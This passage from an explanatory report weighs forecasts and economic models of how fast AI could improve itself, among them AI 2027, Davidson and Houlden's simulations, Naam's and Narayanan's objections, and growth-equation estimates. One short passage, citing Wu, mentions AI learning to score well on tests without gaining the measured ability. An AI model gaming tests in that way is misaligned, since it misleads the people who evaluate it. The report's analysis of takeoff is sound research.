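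For comparison, three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT, and another three separated ChatGPT from o3, OpenAI's reasoning model. Six years of progress would multiply effective compute by a million. Davidson and Houlden, using an estimate by Greenblatt, suggest that this could turn 30,000 expert-level AI researchers into 30 million superintelligent ones, each thinking 120 times as fast as a human. The chance of six years of progress in one year must lie between the 18 percent for ten years of progress and the 57 percent for three.

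Assuming fixed compute probably makes these results too low, since companies would keep buying chips. Other assumptions tend to make them too high. Earlier AI systems would already have found many of the easiest improvements, and the simulation never stops for people to understand the new systems or test their safety. Davidson and Houlden also ran a version in which automation arrives gradually, and it led to the same broad conclusion.

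### AI 2027 and its revisions

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a detailed scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025. The forecast behind it, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), assumed that a superhuman coder would arrive in March 2027 and estimated the time from there to superintelligence. For each stage, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed how long human researchers would need to reach the next one without AI, and how much AI would speed up the research. They too assumed no increase in training compute.

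| Milestone | Median date | Speed-up of research | Human-only time to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | 5 times | 4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | 25 times | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 times | 95 years |
| Superintelligence | April 2028 | 2,000 times | |

The superhuman coder matches the best human coders but is much faster and cheaper. It writes code perhaps a hundred times as fast as people but speeds up research only fivefold, because researchers still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. A superhuman AI researcher can make those decisions as well as the best human. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15 percent chance that the first superhuman coder would already have this ability.

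The human-only estimates add up to 118 years of research, which AI completes in about 13 months. For example, the stage after the superhuman AI researcher would take humans alone 19 years. That work would take nine months at 25 times the human pace and four weeks at 250 times. The speed-up rises from 25 to 250 times during the stage, and the median dates for its start and end are four months apart.

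Most of these figures are intuitive guesses. The 80 percent range runs from 2.4 years to a million years for the last human-only estimate, and from June 2027 to after 2100 for the arrival of superintelligence. The forecast is therefore a reason to take a one-year takeoff seriously, but it does little to rule out a much slower one. Davidson and Houlden's simulation gives about a 20 percent chance of a takeoff faster than the AI 2027 median.

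The group's December 2025 model produced a slower median takeoff, with a 38 percent chance of one as fast as the original median. The new model focuses on "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from their results. In the median case, better taste alone could not sustain the acceleration, because each doubling of the speed-up would take 20 percent longer than the last. In AXRP's *50*, an August 2026 interview, Lifland gave a median estimate of two years from fully automated coding to superintelligence, with about a 20 percent chance of ten years or more. He said the most important unknown for a fast intelligence explosion was how quickly AI gains research taste, and that nobody had publicly studied it.

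The group's forecasts of when takeoff would start have also moved back and forth. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), made only a slight further change. Then METR published its assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used that assessment to calculate that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate, which put actual progress about five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4 percent.

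All the forecasters in the group now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks before 2028. One of their methods extends the recent growth in research taste in a straight line, without further acceleration, and projects a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027.

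A forecast that changes this much after one report may change again after the next. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below half. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Kokotajlo gave more than a 50 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert. The researcher Ege Erdil gave about 20 percent.

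### The argument from mathematics

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind in the same month, largely because of what AI had done in mathematics. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030, perhaps as early as 2027.

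AI went from weak to dominant at well-defined problems in about two years. In 2024, AI models could barely solve any problems in a high-school mathematics competition. In 2025, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Early in 2026, it was solving open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, though perhaps only ones that few people had tried. By the fall, an AI had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours.

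Patel thinks AI research will follow mathematics because it rewards the same strengths. In mathematics, AI has done best on problems where it can check its answers, try many approaches and combine ideas from different fields. It has done much less to create new theories, and Patel notes that Ord has found very little evidence that current systems can ask powerful questions or open up new areas of mathematics. This weakness matters a great deal to mathematicians, who often value a problem mainly for the theory it leads to. But AI companies mainly want a method that trains a better model, and they will use it whether or not anyone understands why it works.

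Patel gives the example of the transformer, published in 2017. Many researchers had already identified attention, its central mechanism, as a way to speed up training and carry information across long texts. An AI researcher told Patel that someone could have invented it two years earlier. If so, a persistent system that read everything and tried many combinations might have found it sooner.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers a reader who uses AI at work every day and has seen nothing like the progress Patel described. Patel agrees that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. But he expects AI to become good at AI research first, and those systems to build more general ones. A year of automated research might then bring as much progress as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. The reader's experience is therefore good evidence about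 how useful AI is in most jobs today, but weaker evidence about how fast it can improve.

Another reader, Cindy Wu, argued that much of the difficulty lies in deciding what to measure. An AI can learn to score well on a test without gaining the ability the test was meant to measure, and someone has to create the data and practice tasks that prevent this. Patel replied that AI research has many solid measures, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He added that good learning methods usually help well beyond their original purpose. For example, researchers designed the transformer for translation, and it later proved useful for generating images.

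On data, Patel cited a study he had commissioned of models' initial training on large collections of text. In that study, better data explained more of the improvement between 2019 and 2026 than better model designs did. But most of the better data came from improving filters and generating text with AI, which AI researchers can do without expertise in other fields. This answers part of Wu's objection. The study is less informative about the practice tasks that models learn from later in training, where the wrong measure is most likely to teach the wrong behavior.

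The comparison with mathematics is also weaker where experiments need a lot of computing power. A computer can check a formal proof with little computation, but a new training method may work in a small model and fail in a large one. Patel's general-relativity test would require training a model on old texts before anyone could score it. Kokotajlo and Lifland had already allowed for a related problem in 2025, when they gave a 30 percent chance that getting from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher would take new scientific ideas. One possible reason was that research is much harder to grade than code. Progress in mathematics makes that obstacle look less serious, but it does not show that AI can choose good experiments when each one takes a lot of computing power.

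The three forecasts from November 2026 should not count as independent evidence for a short takeoff. Christiano, the AI Futures Project and Patel all relied on METR's assessment, and Christiano and Patel both emphasized the results in mathematics. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote AI 2027, also helped Patel research and write his essay.

### What has to be true

The most basic premise is that AI can take over the whole research process, including the choice of experiments. If people still had to make those choices, they would limit the pace of research, no matter how quickly AI wrote the code. Claude has designed experiments within a project that people had defined, but there is much less evidence that AI can choose which projects to pursue.

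The extra AI researchers must also speed up progress without a matching increase in experiment compute. Davidson and Houlden's initial speed-up depends on this premise. If hundreds of times as much research labor only doubled the pace of software progress, software alone would produce about one year's worth of progress in the first year, no more than companies were already achieving with software and new chips together.

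A takeoff of a few months would probably require both high returns to research and a great deal of room for software to improve. A large and lasting initial speed-up could be enough to produce three years of progress in one year.

Even a large gain in effective compute leads to superintelligence only if it keeps making AI more capable across many fields. Davidson and Houlden assume that each doubling of effective compute will add as much capability as doublings have in recent years. Patel expects AI that is unusually good at AI research to produce systems that are good at nearly everything. But progress could stay concentrated in tasks whose results computers can check.

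Finally, a takeoff this fast would require companies to keep going at full speed. The AI Futures Project's 2027 forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, though the group calls for a pause or a much slower pace. Christiano wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect the algorithms from theft. He thinks the security work alone would take at least months, and possibly six to twelve, which is about as long as the entire takeoff in AI 2027.

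## The case for a transition of many years

Several writers expect AI to keep improving quickly for a long time without an intelligence explosion, though for different reasons. The futurist Ramez Naam thinks each gain in AI capability is harder to achieve than the last, so self-improvement cannot sustain itself. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that even a revolutionary technology changes the economy only as fast as people can put it to use. Erdil, who gave lower odds than Kokotajlo of an explosion before 2029, doubts that better software alone can take AI far past human level.

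Naam's argument is about how fast AI capabilities improve, while Narayanan and Kapoor's is mainly about how fast the economy changes. Erdil's is about whether research is automated before work in general. Any one of these arguments could be wrong without affecting the others.

### Gains that cost more each time

Naam (2026) argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that AI is already superintelligent in narrow fields and will improve extremely fast compared with nearly any other technology. But he estimates that the feedback loop between AI and AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

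In Yudkowsky's reactor analogy, that corresponds to a *k* of roughly 0.1 to 0.2. A 1 percent improvement would lead to a further 0.1 or 0.2 percent, then to a fraction of that, for a total of between 1.11 and 1.25 percent. AI would make its developers more productive, but each improvement would lead to a smaller one. The estimate depends on the returns to research, which the next section covers.

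Naam supports it with several observations:

- **Real research is harder than benchmarks.** OpenAI's models needed human help on much shorter research tasks than their coding scores had suggested.
- **Useful work grows far less than the use of AI.** At OpenAI, each researcher's use of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, rose 124-fold, while the number of experiments each one ran rose only 1.6-fold. Each doubling of tokens therefore went with about 7 percent more experiments.
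- **Keeping up the pace takes ever more resources.** Each extra unit of training or thinking time adds much less than the one before. Naam also cites a statement by Anthropic that stronger models played a key part in sustaining today's rate of progress, so some of AI's help may only offset the growing difficulty.
- **Progress was not visibly accelerating.** At least, Naam saw no sign of it in September 2026.

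The number of experiments is a rough measure of useful work. Better AI might lead researchers to run better experiments rather than more of them, and a company short of chips could not run many more even if its AI were very good.

Like Naam, Lambert (2026) argued that self-improvement is real but does not lead to a fast takeoff. In *Lossy self-improvement*, from March 2026, Lambert expected a year or more of rapid progress but was unsure what language models would master that year beyond coding and operating a computer through text commands. By the fall, research mathematics was one such skill.

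The claim that progress is not accelerating has held up worst. Less than six weeks after Naam's essay, METR published an estimate that development at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed compared with March 2024 to October 2025. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Even the low end would mean that development had accelerated. METR also observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from speeding up further.

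This evidence calls for caution. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) points out that Anthropic commissioned the assessment and redacted the evidence METR had found most useful. METR attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI's help, but with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. These points don't show that the estimate is wrong, but outsiders cannot check the most important evidence for it.

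A doubling in the speed of progress also falls short of self-sustaining acceleration. Davidson, whose simulations gave better than even odds of three years' progress in one year, distinguishes the two. After reading METR's assessment, Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, became much more inclined to expect AI to automate its own research soon, but only moderately more inclined to expect an explosion to follow. The speed of progress had doubled while research labor was growing much faster than before but computing power was not. This rules out the strictest view of the compute bottleneck, that extra labor would make little difference. A shortage of compute could still slow progress later, and Davidson thinks the outcome "could go either way." Naam's conclusion about the loop therefore still stands after the autumn, but with less support than it had in September.

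### Twelve minutes or twenty-seven hours

Naam's claim that real research is harder than benchmarks has become stronger. METR publishes a widely used measure of the longest tasks AI can complete at a given success rate, based on how long each task would take a person. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections of this measure with data from inside two AI companies.

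One projection, based on scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, has the best models on September 1, 2026 completing 26.7-hour tasks with 80 percent success. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which puts the internal figures at about 12 and 9 minutes. Part of the gap exists because the companies' data cover models other than the best. When Naam matches the models, the projection is still 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google. The original AI 2027 scenario is more than 110 times too high for both. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than either forecast implied.

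A likely reason is that benchmarks use tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong, and such tasks tend to be tidier than ordinary work. Critics have suggested that some of the companies' tasks were impossible. If more than a fifth of the tasks of a certain length cannot be done, no AI can reach an 80 percent success rate on them. Critics have also suggested that Anthropic is far ahead of the other two. Naam cannot test this because Anthropic has not released comparable data, and he calls on the company to do so.

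The internal data and METR's assessment can both be right. An AI that reliably finishes only short pieces of messy research can still save its users a lot of time if they give it hundreds a day. But the data count against forecasts that take the date when AI will work alone for months directly from a benchmark trend.

### What a million agents would add

Running enormous numbers of AI researchers might not make up for the limits of each one. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) argues that more agents add speed much more than intelligence. A thousand agents can work through a thousand separate problems at once, but on a single hard problem, the gains from extra agents often shrink very quickly and may stop altogether.

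The disagreement over how fast the gains from adding researchers shrink matters more as their number grows. Davidson and Houlden's simulation assumes, at the median, that doubling the researchers raises the pace of research by about 23 percent. Ten researchers would then be about twice as fast as one, and a billion would be nearly 500 times as fast. If every tenfold increase instead added the same fixed amount, a billion researchers would gain only nine times as much as ten would. Naam finds that the measured gains are far below what explosion models assume, though he says there are fewer experiments than he would like.

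The two sides are partly measuring different things. Davidson and Houlden model the pace of research, while Naam's curves show whether more agents can solve harder problems. If AI progress comes mostly from many moderately hard improvements, speed alone, which Naam concedes, would be enough to accelerate it. His argument is strongest if progress depends on rare conceptual breakthroughs.

In the autumn, OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Many observers credit a large swarm of agents, which is awkward for his argument. The solution shows that a swarm can be part of solving an extremely hard problem. But nobody can tell how much the swarm's size contributed without knowing how a few agents would have done with the same model and more time.

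Naam's view can be tested because he lists measurements to track and has made predictions about newly released Anthropic data. It would be strong evidence against his view if swarms kept solving harder problems as they grew, or if a company's progress kept accelerating without more chips or staff.

### Invention, application and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their view in a 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to the Industrial Revolution, so "normal" does not mean minor. Narayanan restated the argument in a July 2026 lecture to machine learning researchers. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) explains it using electricity. The first stage was invention, in which scientists had to discover the principles of electromagnetism. Companies then had to turn those principles into useful products, such as motors and lamps. Finally, households and factories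 had to adopt these products and change how they worked.

Developing a better AI model is part of the first stage, which a laboratory can speed up without speeding up the last stage much. The later discussion of jobs and output covers the evidence on how long adoption takes.

Narayanan says the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. This is a large exception, because it means the framework describes the economy if no intelligence explosion occurs, but gives little help in judging whether one will. Narayanan also claims, more boldly, that no milestone a company could reach in its laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. Jobs would change radically, but the obstacles to using AI are mostly outside the laboratory and would remain.

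In September 2026, Anthropic published a chart of how much of its research work AI had automated, and some readers took it as a sign of an approaching explosion in AI progress. Narayanan replied that automating a task is different from automating the whole process, and that automating the process does not necessarily speed up progress, let alone cause an explosion. Software engineering is the precedent. A year earlier, many people had expected output to explode and engineers to become obsolete once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many teams have since reached that point, but they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off.

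Narayanan expects the same in most office work. People can hand a task to AI once they understand it well enough to specify it. They still have to do the essential work between those tasks, which is hard to write down, so they continue to set the pace. Narayanan also says that science as a whole has slowed by most measures, even though individual scientists have become more productive. AI could make this worse if scientists all use similar models and end up with similar ideas.

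METR's assessment weakens part of this reply. METR looked at how fast Anthropic's models were improving on the Epoch Capabilities Index, rather than at how much code the company produced, and concluded that AI's help had probably caused most of the speed-up. So in at least one company, automating tasks went together with faster progress. The autumn's events did little to weaken the claim about adoption, because the most dramatic ones happened in mathematics and inside AI companies. Even Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, notes that information technology is about 1 percent of the economy and that well-defined coding is only a small part of that.

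Narayanan's prediction would be wrong if AI took over every task that people could specify in an occupation and employment in that occupation then collapsed within months. It would also be wrong if an AI company removed people from its research process and its progress then jumped. Narayanan takes the second possibility seriously enough to suggest that governments regulate it directly, and welcomed OpenAI's statement that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today" and should wait until it is safe.

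### Automating the economy before research

Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, was in 2025 running Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work, with Tamay Besiroglu. The two expected explosive economic growth but thought an intelligence explosion implausible. In their view, AI takes over jobs across the economy, and the extra output pays for the chips, power plants and data that further progress requires. Fully automating research takes abilities that most other office jobs also need, such as keeping a long project on course, so AI would not do it long before it could automate much else.

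Erdil doubts that there will be a "software-only singularity," in which perhaps ten years of progress would happen in six months without more chips or much more real-world data. Davidson and Houlden simulated this kind of burst. In November 2026, Erdil told Patel that the evidence did not justify high confidence in one, and gave it a 10 to 20 percent chance over the next three years. Patel rounds this to about a 20 percent chance of an explosion before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

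That median is compatible with an explosion in the next three years. If an explosion would also bring full automation, between a fifth and two fifths of the probability that Erdil assigns to full automation before 2040 falls in that period. The median date also doesn't determine how long the takeoff would last. AI could remain somewhat less capable than human researchers until the late 2030s and then improve very quickly.

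Erdil's views have also moved closer to those of people he disagrees with. In 2025 his and Besiroglu's timelines ran to 2045 or later. He and Kokotajlo now agree that their probabilities don't differ hugely, and that society needs a realistic plan either way.

Erdil's order of events became less likely in the autumn. AI has advanced very unevenly, and Patel observes that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but cannot do the work of his video editor. If AI's abilities can be this uneven, a company might automate AI research while most other jobs still need people. Kokotajlo thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, and that other weaknesses, such as the large amount of data AI needs to learn something, would then disappear quickly. But no company has yet automated all of its research, and Naam's figures from OpenAI and Google suggest that much of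 the remaining work is the untidy kind found in other jobs.

There should be better evidence by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence by then. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online game store, and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. If AI took over research completely while still failing at ordinary office work, the idea that broad automation comes first would be wrong. If progress then kept accelerating through several years' worth of advances on much the same chips, Erdil's doubt about software would also be wrong.

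### Forecasts that were too cautious

One objection to all these arguments is that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Naam raises it himself and writes, "I could well be next." In the summer of 2026, even the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts few would call cautious, gave very low odds to the speed-up that it later inferred from METR's assessment in November.

This record is a good reason to distrust distant dates, including Erdil's 2040, but it is weaker evidence about the feedback loop. Forecasters misjudged how soon AI would reach particular levels of ability, and many of those levels were benchmark scores, which Naam argues exaggerate what AI can do in real work. AI has not yet taken over all of AI research, so forecasts of what happens after that have not been tested.

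Someone can also reject an intelligence explosion and still expect a fairly short transition. Noah Smith, the economics blogger who published Naam's essays, is agnostic about the explosion but expects the AI of 2040 to look godlike with or without one. In November, he wrote of growing doubts that debates about AI safety should revolve around whether one will happen (Smith, 2026, *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*).

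Davidson expects automating AI research to make progress two to three times as fast, even if progress never accelerates further. Ten years of progress at the old pace would then take three to five years, and thirty years would take ten to fifteen. A weak feedback loop is therefore not enough for a transition of many years. Getting from human-level AI to superintelligence must also require well over a decade of progress at the old pace, or something must prevent AI from automating the research.

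## Whether each improvement in AI makes the next one easier

AI progress can sustain its own acceleration only if better AI adds enough research labor to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Economists compare these two effects with a standard equation, and much of the dispute over takeoff speed is about the size of one exponent in it.

### The growth equation

Let *A* stand for algorithmic efficiency, and suppose the number of chips is fixed. The equation is:

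dA/dt = k × A^r

The left side is the rate at which *A* rises. The constant *k* sets the speed at the start and has nothing to do with the *k* in Yudkowsky's reactor analogy. The exponent *r* determines how the speed changes as *A* grows. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, k × A^(r − 1), which behaves in one of three ways:

- **If *r* is below 1,** percentage growth falls as *A* rises. Progress continues, but each doubling takes longer than the last.
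- **If *r* is exactly 1,** percentage growth stays constant and every doubling takes the same time.
- **If *r* is above 1,** percentage growth rises and each doubling takes less time than the last. In the model, *A* reaches infinity on a definite date. If *A* starts at 1, that date is 1/(k(r − 1)) years away.

Suppose efficiency starts growing at a pace that would triple it in a year. Then *k* is about 1.1, the natural logarithm of 3. In the model, *A* becomes infinite after about 4.5 years if *r* = 1.2, and after about 0.9 years if *r* = 2. The table shows how many years *A* takes to reach various multiples of its starting value.

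| Exponent *r* | Tenfold | Thousandfold | Millionfold | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 13.6 | 68 | never |
| 1 | 2.1 | 6.3 | 12.6 | never |
| 1.05 | 2.0 | 5.3 | 9.1 | 18 |
| 1.2 | 1.7 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Curves with exponents of 1 and 1.05 reach a tenfold increase only about six weeks apart. It is therefore hard to tell from a few years of data whether the exponent for AI research is above or below 1, even though the two curves eventually diverge widely.

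The initial speed also matters. If automating the research made *k* ten times as large, every time in the table would shrink to a tenth, and the blow-up for *r* = 1.2 would come after about 5.5 months. Even with *r* = 0.8, where progress keeps slowing, efficiency would rise a thousandfold in about 16 months, compared with 3.4 years for *r* = 1.2 without the boost to *k*. A government would probably care more about the size of the initial jump than about whether *r* is above or below 1.

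### Where the exponent comes from

The equation follows from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In that model, the pace of discovery depends on how much effort goes into research and how much people already know. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies it to AI in this form:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here *R* is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for people working in parallel and partly repeating each other's work. If λ is 1, there is no such duplication and doubling the effort doubles the pace; a lower λ means a smaller gain. Davidson and Houlden assume that doubling the researchers raises the pace by about 23 percent, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.3. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β at 0.25 and effort unchanged, each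 doubling of efficiency cuts its percentage growth rate by about 16 percent.

Now let AI do all the research. If a company's methods become twice as efficient, it can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, assuming that the savings in training carry over to running the models. Research effort *R* is then proportional to *A*, so R^λ contributes a factor of A^λ. Multiplying this by A^(1 − β) gives A^(1 + λ − β), and so:

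r = 1 + λ − β

The exponent is above 1 exactly when λ/β, the returns to research, is larger than 1. The two are easy to confuse, especially since Davidson and others also use the letter *r* for the returns to research. With λ at 0.3 and returns to research of 1.2, β is 0.25 and the exponent is only 1.05. Using 1.2 as the exponent in the growth equation would give a blow-up after 4.5 years, when the correct answer at the same starting speed is 18 years.

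The ratio can be above 1 even if ideas get steadily harder to find. Suppose each doubling of efficiency takes 80 percent more research than the one before, but also doubles the number of AI researchers. If no research is duplicated, each doubling then takes about 10 percent less time than the last.

### Why the curve stops short of infinity

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, describes singularities as unbounded machine intelligence or unbounded economic growth in finite time. The equation must stop describing the real world by the date when its solution becomes infinite. The exponent will not stay constant as *A* grows, because some algorithms are already close to their limits. For example, Cunningham and colleagues note that low-level code that uses a chip at 50 percent of its potential can at most double in efficiency.

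Bottlenecks between different parts of the work have a similar effect. Suppose training a model takes two processes, each using half the computing power, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI reduced the computing power needed for that process to zero, total efficiency would only double.

Ord argues that the generation time is a further obstacle. The equation also leaves out growth that speeds up forever without reaching infinity in a finite time, since every constant exponent above 1 does reach it. The length of a takeoff depends on how far efficiency rises before the exponent drops below 1.

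### Estimates from past research

Economists can find the returns to research by dividing the percentage growth of algorithmic efficiency by the percentage growth of research effort over the same years. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) did this with data from several areas of machine learning and computer science, measuring effort by the number of human researchers. They found that AI software is probably improving faster than research effort is growing, which would put the returns above 1.

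Eth and Davidson's result is about what would happen once AI could do all of the research. They think the first such systems could then lead to dramatically more advanced ones within months on the same chips. The result does not imply that a fixed number of human researchers would make faster and faster progress. Human researchers do not multiply when software improves, so with people alone the exponent is 1 − β, which is below 1. Economists have found the same in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where constant growth has required more and more researchers.

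The main weakness is measuring research effort by headcount, because AI companies have added chips as well as people. Suppose efficiency triples each year while the number of researchers doubles. Counting only researchers gives returns to research of about 1.6. But if the chips used for experiments grew even faster, so that total effort also tripled, the returns would be exactly 1. Estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues show staff at the leading AI companies growing two- to threefold a year and the total stock of AI chips growing about 3.3-fold, so whether chips are counted could easily decide the answer.

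Past gains may also be a poor guide to future ones. Tadepalli mentions two that researchers can make only once: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. If such easy corrections produced much of the recent progress, the historical average overstates the gains that remain.

### More researchers or better ones

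In Jones's equation, enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli finds this implausible for AI research. The equation implies that enough first-year computer science students could have developed OpenAI's original GPT models better than Alec Radford, who led the work.

Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress, both of which must be fast enough for acceleration to sustain itself. *Efficiency* is how much research output AI produces per unit of computing power on tasks it can already do. *Capability* is the share of research tasks it can do at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research. Improving capability alone spreads a fixed number of chips over more tasks, without increasing the number of AI researchers.

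In the model, the research tasks that still need humans limit how much AI can raise total research output. Even unlimited AI labor would raise output only about sixfold if AI could do half of all research tasks, and about 370-fold if it could do 90 percent. These figures depend on how well plenty of one kind of research makes up for a shortage of another. Tadepalli takes that value from earlier estimates.

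Tadepalli measures capability by combining METR's record of the longest tasks AI can complete with data on how long research tasks take people. The estimated returns are 3.45 for capability, with a 95 percent range of 0.60 to 8.22, and 1.07 for efficiency, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. Both central estimates are above the threshold of 1, though the one for efficiency is only slightly above it. Acceleration becomes self-sustaining in 49 percent of simulations that draw each input at random from its range.

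That figure mostly reflects ignorance about how fast algorithmic efficiency is rising. Learning the true rate would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, while learning everything else would remove 24 percent. Self-sustaining acceleration occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85 percent of those with the fastest fifth.

The model behind the 49 percent covers only the computing power that runs AI researchers. It leaves out possible shortages of chips for experiments and training, so the 49 percent is not a forecast of a takeoff. The model also relies on METR's task lengths, and Naam's comparison with internal company data suggests that such benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. If so, the capability estimate is probably too high.

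### The loop in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback loop is already strong enough for AI progress to sustain its own acceleration, rather than what would happen after full automation. They multiply three quantities: the returns to research, the extra research effort that comes from more capable AI, and the extra capability that comes from better algorithms. The loop is strong enough if the product, the *loop strength*, is above 1.

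They estimate the returns to research at 1, because both algorithmic efficiency and research effort have roughly tripled each year. They link algorithms to capability using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises by about 6.5 points each time effective compute grows by a factor of *e*, or 2.72. Tripling effective compute therefore adds about 7 points. The loop strength is 6.5 times the proportional gain in research effort per index point, so it exceeds 1 if each point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

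Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. By this calculation, Anthropic would be at the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15 percent more productive.

Nobody has measured that gain directly, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it from the previous two years. In February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding tool Claude Code, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in a survey Anthropic's staff estimated that using Claude made them about four times faster. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, which corresponds to a loop strength of about 0.56. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain.

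Several assumptions support this result, and changing some of them reverses it.

- **Efficiency triples each year.** The studies that Cunningham and colleagues cite range from 2.5-fold a year, for the initial training of the largest models, to tenfold for all methods together. At 2.5-fold the threshold rises to 18 percent per point. At tenfold it falls to about 7 percent, and the observed 9 percent would already be enough. The result flips at about sevenfold.
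- **Research effort also triples.** This leaves out most of the growth in AI labor. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding with AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort is growing faster than threefold, the returns to research are lower and the threshold is higher.
- **The fourfold speed-up is real.** Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely too high. Technical workers whom METR surveyed reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which works out at 2 to 4 percent per point. The effect on research as a whole is smaller still, because labor is only one of its inputs.
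- **The gain is spread evenly over the 16 points.** It probably grew along the way. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points, it was about 19 percent per point there, which is above the threshold.
- **Better algorithms work as well as more chips.** The 6.5 comes from comparing models trained with different amounts of computing power. But some algorithmic advances pay off only in larger training runs. On a fixed number of chips, such advances would add less capability than the formula assumes.

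The last problem may exist partly because companies had little reason to look for methods suited to small training runs while they could keep buying chips. An AI told to improve itself on fixed hardware might look for such methods and find them.

In a note published by METR (2026), Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, two of the paper's nine authors, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They discuss several ways an acceleration could fizzle out but do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

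### Whether later figures change the result

METR's November assessment of Anthropic came after the calibration. If AI caused 80 percent of the doubling in pace, as METR guessed, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. Using that figure in the calibration would require converting it into a gain in research effort, and the conversion depends on how much researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work.

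Without duplication, a pace 1.8 times as fast takes 1.8 times the effort, and the loop strength would be only about 0.24 if that gain came over the same 16 points. With duplication as heavy as Davidson and Houlden assume, the same pace takes about seven times the effort, and the loop strength would be 0.8. METR's figure covers all of Anthropic's progress, including the part that came from larger training runs. Smith quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Progress in algorithms alone must therefore have sped up more than twofold, which could push the estimate above 1.

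These numbers are rough because METR used Anthropic's internal version of the capability index, whose points may not match those of the public version. The November figures neither confirm nor overturn the September result, but they make it harder to be confident that the loop is far below the threshold.

According to Wissner-Gross (2026), in *Welcome to December 6, 2026*, most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which one commentator saw as significant evidence for a software-driven takeoff. If models improved this much without very large training runs, algorithmic efficiency may have grown faster than threefold a year. Calculating the growth rate would require knowing how much compute was used for each model, which Cunningham and colleagues had asked AI companies to disclose.

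### Narrow and broad capabilities

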